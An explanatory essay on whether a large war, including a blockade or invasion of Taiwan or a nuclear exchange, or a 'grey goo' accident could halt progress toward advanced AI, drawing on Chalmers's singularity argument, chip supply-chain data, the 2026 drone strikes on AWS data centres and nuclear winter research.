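# Could global war or a "grey goo" accident halt progress before advanced AI?

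## What does it mean for a disaster to halt progress toward advanced AI?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, and arguments that somebody will usually include the condition that no disaster stops technological progress first. The philosopher David Chalmers named global war and "grey goo" when he spelled out this condition in 2010. Grey goo is a hypothetical accident in which tiny self-copying machines multiply out of control and consume living matter. Major powers have fought each other many times and have the weapons to do it again, but nobody has built the kind of machine that grey goo requires.

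### The argument and its condition

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also design machines better than humans do, so it could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

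Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was more careful: he broke the reasoning into steps and attached the same qualification to each. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises, lightly reworded, are:

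1. Humans will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose conservative readings because many advocates of the idea at the time expected the whole sequence within a few decades.

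He gives two arguments for the claim that humans will build AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and humans will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The step to AI+ relies on people being able to improve most methods of building software once they have them, and the step to AI++ is essentially Good's argument.

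A disaster could interrupt any of these steps, and Chalmers adds that AI systems might cause one themselves. But a war or accident that comes before AI exists bears only on the claim that humans will build AI, since the other premises describe what happens afterwards. (Advanced AI, as defined above, falls somewhere between Chalmers's AI and his AI+. An average human is a lower bar than human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks.)

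### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His first example is a nuclear war, which might "set back our technological capacity enormously". He also mentions that people might decide superintelligence would be bad and block the research.

The "absent defeaters" clause would make the argument empty if a defeater were anything at all that prevents superintelligence. The conclusion would then be "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it", which nobody could deny. Chalmers avoids this by tying the definition to a capacity. Suppose there is still no AI in the year 2400. If a nuclear war in 2060 wrecked the world's industry and nobody ever rebuilt it, the premise that humans will build AI absent defeaters could still be true, because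 a defeater occurred. If researchers instead spent four peaceful, well-funded centuries on the problem and failed, the premise was false, because humans lacked the capacity and a missing capacity is not a defeater. Similarly, if intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, or each gain in intelligence makes the next one smaller, that is not a defeater either. Chalmers treats these possibilities as objections to the argument itself, and he has to answer them on their merits.

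The boundary is somewhat unclear, as he admits in a footnote. If a world has too little energy to run AI, circumstances might be blocking a capacity, or the capacity might never have existed. His own example raises a similar problem, since a nuclear war that sets back technological capacity seems to destroy a capacity rather than prevent its use. The most natural fix is to read "capacity" as what humanity could achieve from here in the long run if circumstances stayed reasonably good. On that reading, war and grey goo both clearly count as circumstances that block a capacity.

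Chalmers assumes that whoever has the capacity to do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So he divides defeaters according to what is missing:

- Motivational defeaters are failures of will. Researchers lose interest, or somebody actively prevents the work.
- Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, which include disasters and shortages of resources such as energy or money.

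Chalmers gives global war and grey goo as examples of disasters, and writes that he cannot exclude that one of them will "stop technological progress entirely before AI or AI+ is reached". War does not fit perfectly into his division between disasters and active prevention, because he also lists military force as a means of active prevention. If one state bombed another's data centres to keep it from building AI, the attacker would be trying to prevent AI, but the victim's researchers would lose their computers just as they might in a disaster.

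### How others ranked the obstacle

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), also included "societal collapse" among the "speed bumps" that could slow the arrival of AI, along with less dramatic ones such as an end to the steady improvement of computer chips. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), adopted Chalmers's term "manifestation obstacles", which covers disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Hutter's example of a disaster is that self-destruction or a natural catastrophe might wipe out the human race, which is more extreme than a setback to industry.

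Chalmers and Hutter both thought lack of motivation was a more likely obstacle than disaster. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious threat to his conclusion, more serious than any ceiling on intelligence, and says that "the most likely defeaters are motivational". Hutter calls disinclination the "most (but not very) likely" defeater. He doubts that it is very likely because resisting technology and market forces politically is so difficult, and he cites the slow progress of climate negotiations. Chalmers reports a similar doubt from a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about whether the US government might try to prevent AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

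These rankings are only modest evidence about war or grey goo. Neither author estimates how often wars on that scale occur or what they would do to industry. A ranking is also compatible with almost any absolute probability, so disaster could be less likely than disinclination and still be likely enough to matter.

Chalmers's argument also does not require disasters to be improbable. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, again titled *The Singularity*, he responds to the philosopher Jesse Prinz's suggestion that humanity may destroy itself through disease, environmental damage or weapons before it builds superintelligence. "Perhaps so, perhaps not," Chalmers answers, and says he is happy enough with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come absent defeaters. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it means that someone could accept every premise and still think superintelligence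 will probably never arrive, if they thought a disaster was likely enough.

### How much progress is left to interrupt

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, AI systems do a good deal of skilled intellectual work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Performance on ordinary paid work is lower but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*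 reports that the best agent scored 2.5% at the benchmark's release, and that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, scored 15.8%. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks in November, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*. A disaster could therefore still interrupt progress toward advanced AI, but much less of that progress remains to be made than in 2010.

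### What AI progress needs

A disaster would halt progress toward advanced AI by taking away something it depends on. AI companies need specialised chips, data centres, electricity, researchers, money, and institutions stable enough for investors to provide that money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, tracks similar inputs: compute (processing power), data centres, energy costs and open-source software.

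Growth in compute accounts for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. Part of this growth comes from better chips, since a dollar has bought about 49% more AI chip performance each year since 2023. Companies have also bought far more chips and run them for longer. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year, and demand still exceeds supply.

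That growth rate makes the field quite sensitive to an interruption in supply. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, roughly 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was delivered within the past twelve months (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). If deliveries stopped tomorrow, companies could go on doing research with the chips they have, but after a year they would own only about 40% of the computing power they would otherwise have had, and after two years 16%.

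The chips sit in a fairly small number of very large buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Sites this large draw close to a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes. Capacity is also uneven between countries. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI examined has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The effect of a war on AI would therefore depend a lot on which countries it reached.

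Developing advanced AI is expensive. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. It also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Investors provide this money because they expect contracts, courts and markets to work for years to come. This institutional stability is the hardest input to measure, and it could plausibly fail before a disaster damages any buildings.

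Researchers and computers are less separate as inputs to AI progress than they used to be, because AI now does some of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI itself (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). If the estimate is roughly right, a company that lost its data centres would also lose part of its research workforce.

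### Delay, halt and permanent halt

Chalmers's two descriptions of disaster differ in strength. A war that sets technology back enormously might cost a few decades, while one that stops progress entirely might end it for good, and he does not say how long either interruption would last. Three terms keep the cases apart:

- A delay slows progress toward advanced AI by months or years.
- A halt stops it for decades or more.
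- A permanent halt means that it never resumes.

Losing a single input would probably only delay progress, provided the means of replacing it survived. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. That figure is for peacetime, when suppliers and the power grid are working, so rebuilding during or after a war would take longer. Still, if every large AI data centre burned down and nothing else changed, the loss would probably set progress back several years. The same seems true of a financial crash that cut off investment.

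To halt progress, a disaster would have to be worse than that, destroying the capacity to replace what was lost and preventing its recovery for decades. That capacity consists of the chip factories and the firms that equip them, the power grid, people with the relevant skills, and the trade that connects them all. A permanent halt requires either human extinction, as in Hutter's example, or a collapse from which no later society ever regains modern technology. Grey goo in its most extreme form would cause a permanent halt directly, by consuming the living things that humans depend on. War would do so less directly and is much less certain to do so at all.

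How severe a disaster must be to matter also depends on the claim it threatens. Chalmers's premise allows centuries for building AI, so even a fifty-year halt would leave plenty of time. Recent forecasts allow far less. Lifland and colleagues think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That exception covers a motivational defeater, a choice to slow down, but doesn't mention disasters. A war that cut off chip supplies for five years could easily make their forecast wrong but would hardly affect Chalmers's premise.

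## How could a war without nuclear weapons stop AI progress?

A war without nuclear weapons would threaten AI progress mainly by cutting off the supply of chips. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims. War can also destroy the data centres where the chips run, as Iranian drones did to Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026. A war over Taiwan would do far more damage than those strikes, but it would probably delay advanced AI by a few years rather than halt it, because many of the companies that could rebuild the industry are in other countries.

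### From design to data centre

Making an AI chip and putting it to work takes roughly six steps, and at several of them one company or country has most of the market.

1. A company designs the chip. Nvidia, an American firm, leads here: Epoch AI estimates that its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest.
2. An equipment maker builds the lithography machines, which use light to print the design onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines.
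3. A fab, or chip factory, turns the wafers into chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does this for Nvidia and most of its rivals. Kumar puts TSMC's share at more than half of all the world's chips and more than 90% of the advanced ones.
4. Memory makers supply stacks of very fast memory that sit beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.
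5. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC and other Taiwanese firms do most of this work too.
6. Manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, and cloud companies install the servers in data centres and connect them to a power supply. By the count of Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

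AI hardware depends on Taiwan for more than chip fabrication. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there. A competing system from AMD depends on at least five Taiwanese packaging and server companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip.

ASML and TSMC are the hardest companies to replace. If ASML's factory closed, chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own, so output would stop growing some time before it began to fall. The supply of new AI chips would collapse within months if TSMC's Taiwanese fabs closed. Chip design is much less exposed, since engineers can copy their files and work from almost anywhere.

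### How fast is production spreading?

Kumar's 90% figure is TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's. Taiwan's share is somewhat lower because TSMC also has fabs abroad, though Kumar says the company still does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan.

TSMC is now building a lot of capacity outside Taiwan. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company is investing $250 billion in ten American plants. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, argues that the industry's new ties abroad are making the supply chain more diversified and resilient (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's chips link global partners, strengthen supply chain*, 2026).

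In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Sherry Hsiao doubts that the American plants will come soon enough. Hsiao points to shortages of labour and water, and thinks Taiwanese investment may make little difference before US-China competition over AI reaches a decisive stage.

TSMC's experience with its first large plant in Arizona supports Hsiao's doubt. TSMC announced the plant in 2020 and began volume production at the end of 2024. At that pace, a plant that breaks ground today would produce few chips before 2030. Fabrication is also only one of the six steps. When TSMC made its first Nvidia AI wafers in Arizona in 2025, they still needed advanced packaging in Taiwan. So if a war began in the next two or three years, the rest of the world would have some capacity to make AI chips, but nowhere near enough to replace Taiwan's.

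### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

Suppose China stopped ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan but did not attack the island. Exports would stop first, leaving finished chips and servers in warehouses. AI companies elsewhere would receive only the shipments that had already left.

Those companies probably have no large reserve of chips, because demand still exceeds supply and buyers tend to install chips about as fast as they arrive. Chips and servers already in the supply chain outside Taiwan might keep new data centres opening for a few months. The chips already running, most of them in the United States, would be unaffected.

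Taiwan would meanwhile start to run short of fuel. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July 2026 that a complete cut in the island's energy supply could do more economic damage than the Great Depression. He noted that Taiwan depends heavily on fuel shipped by sea, and that a fab usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal after it stops (何, 2026, *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險 經濟部：半導體供應鏈具高度韌性*). Natural gas is the weakest point because it generates close to half of Taiwan's electricity and is difficult to store, so reserves last weeks at most. The government could keep the fabs running for longer by rationing power and giving them priority, but they also need imported chemicals and spare parts.

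Even a short blackout at an advanced fab is expensive, because a wafer takes about 90 days to pass through and a sudden loss of power can ruin much of the work in progress. If the fabs lost power for two months, then took three to restart and another three to finish their first new wafers, customers would go without normal deliveries for about eight months, which is a serious interruption but less than a year's delay.

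Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs dismissed Gelsinger's concerns, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). It relied mainly on the industry's record, saying that fabs had restarted quickly after several major earthquakes, and that Taiwan had never suffered a complete interruption of its chip supply chain and had sped up deliveries during past global shortages, according to the Central News Agency's (中央社) *駁季辛格示警 經濟部：台灣能源及供應鏈韌性高* (2026).

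This reply only partly answers the warning. The earthquakes are good evidence that engineers can repair and restart fabs quickly when they have power, parts and open ports, but a blockade would take those away. Nobody has blockaded Taiwan since it became a major chipmaker, so the fact that supply has never stopped completely is very weak evidence about what a blockade would do.

### What an invasion would do

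An invasion could destroy the fabs or leave them useless, and both sides might have reasons to do this. Kumar reports that an article in a US Army journal advocated bombing TSMC's fabs if China invaded, to keep them out of Chinese hands. American planners have also considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to protect the plants. ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely, and the Netherlands has simulated an invasion to assess the risks. So even if the buildings survived, whoever held them might lack both working machines and the people who know how to run them.

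Replacing the fabs would take years. The Arizona plant took more than four years from announcement to volume production, in peacetime and with help from TSMC's engineers and suppliers in Taiwan. After an invasion, other countries would have to replace many plants at once, and ASML builds only a few dozen EUV machines a year. Samsung, Intel and TSMC could expand their existing plants outside Taiwan somewhat sooner. A reasonable guess is that the supply of advanced chips would start to recover after two or three years and would need well over five to return to its old level.

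China would lose less than the United States, at least in chips. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, this suggests that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan. The article also describes the American lead in AI as generally believed to be a matter of months. If that's right, a war could badly hurt American AI companies while Chinese ones continued with fewer and slower chips, unless the fighting or a blockade of China damaged the Chinese companies too.

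A war over Taiwan alone could remove most of the supply of AI chips, but halting progress for decades would take a long war on at least three continents. The fighting would have to destroy ASML and its suppliers in Europe, the memory plants in South Korea and the fabs in the United States, and then keep anyone from rebuilding them. Conventional weapons could in principle do this, since bombing in the Second World War destroyed a great deal of industry on several continents.

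### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

War has already damaged data centres, the last step of the chain. In early March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

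AWS's backup system failed during the strikes. The company divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres set some distance apart, with their own power and water. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. This protects against fires and power cuts, which would rarely affect two zones at once, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE together (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Three large banks reported outages, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery service, went down. Some customers could not legally move their data out of the country, so they had to wait for repairs.

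Christian writes of "widespread regional and global disruptions", while Chan describes the disruption as localised and limited. Every affected business that Christian names operates in the Gulf, so Chan's description seems more accurate, at least outside that region.

The repairs have gone badly. On 3 March AWS said that recovery in the UAE was progressing. By 30 April it expected the work to take several months and still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services were designed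 to withstand. In March it had reported only one damaged site there. AWS is replacing the equipment but has given no date for reopening.

Most customers were still able to resume work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could reach, because AWS runs 39 regions around the world and the war affected two of them. The lost sites also provided mostly ordinary cloud services such as storage, databases and rented servers. A company training a large AI model at one enormous site would have a harder time finding a substitute. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

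### Did the strikes set back the Gulf's AI plans?

The Gulf states had planned to become a major centre for AI. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together committed about $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, according to figures in *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The largest project was a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, several times as much as any AI data centre uses today.

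Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes did not change the Gulf's AI plans, because the money comes from governments that can wait decades for a return, and the region still has cheap energy and is still close to users in South Asia and East Africa. He also points out that air defences did quite well. Only about 5% of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones that Iran had launched by 6 May hit anything. Brookfield, a large investor, has confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar will go ahead.

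Others expect more lasting harm. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told The Next Web that the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf". New data centres there will probably cost more and take longer to build, since owners will have to pay for stronger buildings, defences against drones and higher insurance premiums. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all its investments in the Middle East after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*.

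The interception figures are less reassuring than Soliman suggests. Five per cent of about 7,400 weapons is still some 400 hits, and a data centre is large and cannot move. He estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $30–50 billion to build. An attacker that launched a few hundred cheap drones at one such site could expect several to get through.

The UAE's actions since then are the best evidence on this dispute. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government was revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus because of the war, as The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports. Construction of the first phase, which includes the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, should continue on schedule with better protection against air attack. The rest will probably be split among several sites around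 the country, with some facilities underground or inside mountains, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting. Soliman therefore seems right that the Gulf states have not given up, though Mehta also seems right that the war has made their plans slower and more expensive. Those delays and added expenses are far from enough to stop AI progress worldwide.

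The war affected energy supplies far beyond the area the drones reached. Soliman reports that prices surged when oil and liquefied natural gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz were interrupted, and that advanced Asian economies depend heavily on these supplies. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's AI processors and memory, import nearly all their gas by ship. A long closure of the strait could therefore reduce chip production without any fighting near the fabs. The Next Web also describes energy as a global problem for AI data centres and mentions that OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom.

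### How long would the delay be?

A simple calculation gives a rough sense of how much delay a loss of chip supply would cause. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Li estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If the present stock is 1, two years of peace at that rate would raise it to 2.6 × 2.6, or about 6.8.

Suppose a war limits additions to 0.2 a year, about a third of what chipmakers delivered in the past year and an eighth of what they would otherwise deliver in the next. That figure is fairly generous for a war that closed all of Taiwan's fabs, since the rest of the world makes only a small share of advanced chips. After two years the stock would be 1.4.

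The setback is the difference between the length of the war and the time that normal growth would have needed to reach the same stock:

setback = 2 − ln(1.4) / ln(2.6) ≈ 2 − 0.35 ≈ 1.6 years

After two years of war, the world would have the computing power it would otherwise have had after about four months. That is almost 80% less than it would have had without the war, but computing power grows so fast that the loss amounts to a delay of less than two years.

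The result barely depends on the exact growth rate. Epoch AI has also estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, and with that figure the setback is 1.7 years. The result also depends little on how many chips are added during the interruption, since with none the setback would be exactly two years. As long as the existing chips keep running, an interruption in supply cannot set computing power back by more than the length of the interruption.

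Better algorithms would shrink the setback, because researchers could keep improving software for the chips they have. Suppose software improvements normally triple what a given chip can achieve each year. Useful computing power then grows 7.8-fold a year in peacetime (2.6 × 3). If software kept improving at that rate during the two-year war, useful computing power would grow 12.6-fold over the war (1.4 × 3 × 3), and the setback would fall to about 0.8 years.

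That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and AI systems that help with the research need chips too. If better software only doubled what a chip can achieve each year during the war, the setback would be about 1.2 years. The tripling is an assumption, and real rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But part of that fall comes from better chips, and matching an old model cheaply is easier than building a better one.

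Other effects of war would enlarge the setback:

- Chips wear out. If a tenth of the stock failed each year, it would stand at about 1.2 after two years, and the setback without software gains would be 1.8 years. Wear would probably be slower than this at first, since most of the stock is so new.
- Data centres could lose power. At the start of 2026 the world's AI chips already needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A government short of electricity might well cut off data centres before hospitals and arms factories.
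- Armed forces could requisition chips. Soliman notes that militaries increasingly use AI for logistics, intelligence and choosing targets, so they would have obvious uses for them. Some military work might also advance AI, but much of it would simply run existing models.

If power cuts and requisition together took half of the computing power left after wear, researchers would have about 0.6 units, less than when the war began, and the setback would be 2.5 years. Researchers would regain much of the half that was taken when the war ended, because the chips would still exist. Bombing large data centres would have a more lasting effect.

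The length of the shortage matters more than any of these adjustments. If the fabs survived a two-year blockade, production could recover within a year or so after it ended, and the total delay might stay close to two years. If an invasion destroyed the fabs and additions stayed at 0.2 for five years while other countries built replacements, the stock would only double in that time, and the delay would be about 4.3 years without accounting for better software.

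## What would a nuclear war do to science and industry?

A nuclear war could take away every input to AI progress at once: chips, data centres, electricity, researchers, and the trade and finance that connect them. The damage would depend on where the weapons fell and on how much soot burning cities sent into the upper atmosphere, an amount scientists dispute. A war between India and Pakistan would probably delay advanced AI rather than halt it. A war between the United States and Russia that also reached East Asia would probably halt progress for decades, even if it produced little soot. Studies of nuclear war don't estimate its effect on AI, so these judgements are inferences from their findings about cities, power grids and harvests.

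### Blast and fire

The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia hold roughly 11,100 of them, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, suggests that a country would fire only about half its arsenal in a nuclear war. It proposes that researchers model four scenarios: a single detonation, 150 warheads between regional powers, 400 in a moderate exchange between major powers, and 2,000 in a large one.

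The heat from a nuclear explosion starts fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows knocks down buildings and starts more fires. Any laboratory, data centre or fab inside the burned area is destroyed. Even in peacetime, rebuilding takes at least two years for a large data centre and four or more for an advanced fab. Experienced chip engineers and AI researchers would take longer to replace.

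Production usually falls by more than the share of factories destroyed, because the surviving factories lose their suppliers. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which countries would best withstand a global catastrophe, gives the example of Japan in the Second World War, which lost around 30% of its industrial capacity but around 80% of its production. Part of that drop came from the Allied blockade, so bombing alone would have reduced production somewhat less. Chip production would probably fall further than Japan's did for the same share of plants destroyed, because several steps in making chips each depend on one or two companies.

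### Fallout

A weapon that explodes on or near the ground draws up soil and rubble, which fall back as radioactive dust, mostly downwind and within a day. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate from this dust falls tenfold with each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it drops to about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks.

Fallout would do little harm to the chips in a data centre, but it would keep away the people who run and repair it and the trucks that bring fuel for its generators. The disruption would last weeks in most places and months or years in the worst-hit ones. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied nuclear war since the 1980s, thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice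 for a lecture at Stanford. Fallout would probably be among the smaller effects on AI as well.

### Electromagnetic pulse and the power grid

A warhead that explodes above the atmosphere burns no cities, but it produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment as far away as the horizon. For an explosion 400 kilometres up, the horizon is about 2,200 kilometres away, so a single warhead over Kansas would expose most of the United States. The pulse weakens with distance. Engineers divide it into three parts:

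- E1 lasts a tiny fraction of a second and can burn out electronics.
- E2 is similar to lightning, so ordinary lightning protection helps against it.
- E3 lasts for seconds or minutes and resembles a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance that the sun causes in the Earth's magnetic field. It drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers connected to them.

Electricity would be the first input lost. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel for one to a few days. If the pulse only tripped safety switches, operators might restore most of the grid within weeks, but if it destroyed many large transformers, repairs could take years, because manufacturers build these to order and buyers already wait a long time for them. Jehn and colleagues add that operators need working communications to restart a grid, which themselves need electricity.

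Nobody knows which of these outcomes is more likely. Estimates of the harm from a severe geomagnetic storm, the closest natural comparison to E3, range from a manageable disruption to a loss of 10–15% of the global economy. The United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan have tried to protect some equipment, but no country has done so on a large scale.

It is also unclear how many AI chips would survive E1, since metal buildings and server racks give some shielding. If most did, such an attack on the United States might delay AI by a few months to a few years. If E1 destroyed most of them, American companies would have to buy new ones, but the fabs in Taiwan and South Korea would still be working.

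### How burning cities could cool the planet

The largest estimates of harm come from nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by soot. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues, in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, followed its consequences from the soot to the dinner table. They compared six wars that would put between 5 and 150 teragrams of soot into the stratosphere (a teragram, or Tg, is a million tonnes). The argument has six steps:

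1. Weapons used: a war sets fire to many cities within a few days.
2. Fuel burned: buildings, vehicles and fuel depots burn and give off black soot. The amount depends on how much flammable material each city contains and how much of it catches fire.
3. Soot lofted: rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Above about 12 kilometres there is no rain, so soot can stay for years. Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, explain that sunlight also heats the dark smoke, which makes it rise further.
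4. Sunlight blocked: the soot spreads around the world. Over farmland, Xia's team found that sunlight would fall by 10 watts per square metre with 5 Tg of soot and 130 with 150 Tg.
5. Temperature: farmland would cool by 1.5 °C at most in the smallest case and 14.8 °C in the largest. The whole planet was on average about 5 °C colder than now in the last Ice Age. The cooling would peak within two years and last for more than ten.
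6. Harvest: calories from the main crops would fall by 7% in the smallest case, by up to 50% with 47 Tg, and by around 90% with 150 Tg.

The researchers fed the output of one climate model into separate models of crops and of sea fisheries. They then worked out how many people each country could feed from its own production, and how many would have no food by the end of the second year:

| Soot (Tg) | War | Warheads and yield | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
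|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 × 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 × 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 × 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 × 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 × 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | US and allies–Russia | 4,400 × 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

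(A kiloton, kt, is the explosive energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kt.)

The famine figures assume that all international trade in food stops, farmers don't switch to hardier crops, and each country gives half its animal feed to people. If people instead ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but some trade and adaptation seem likely, so the figures for the smaller wars are probably too high for the amount of soot assumed. With 150 Tg, there would be too little food however people shared it.

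### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, reached a very different conclusion about a war between India and Pakistan. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The team works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They modelled the same war as Robock's group, with 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons on each side, but simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot they would send up. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the 5 Tg usually assumed, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain would remove it.

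The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed directly in the upper atmosphere, and got cooling similar to that in earlier studies. So the two groups mostly agree about what soot would do once it reached the upper atmosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares their work, traces their disagreement to the amount of soot and the kind of fire.

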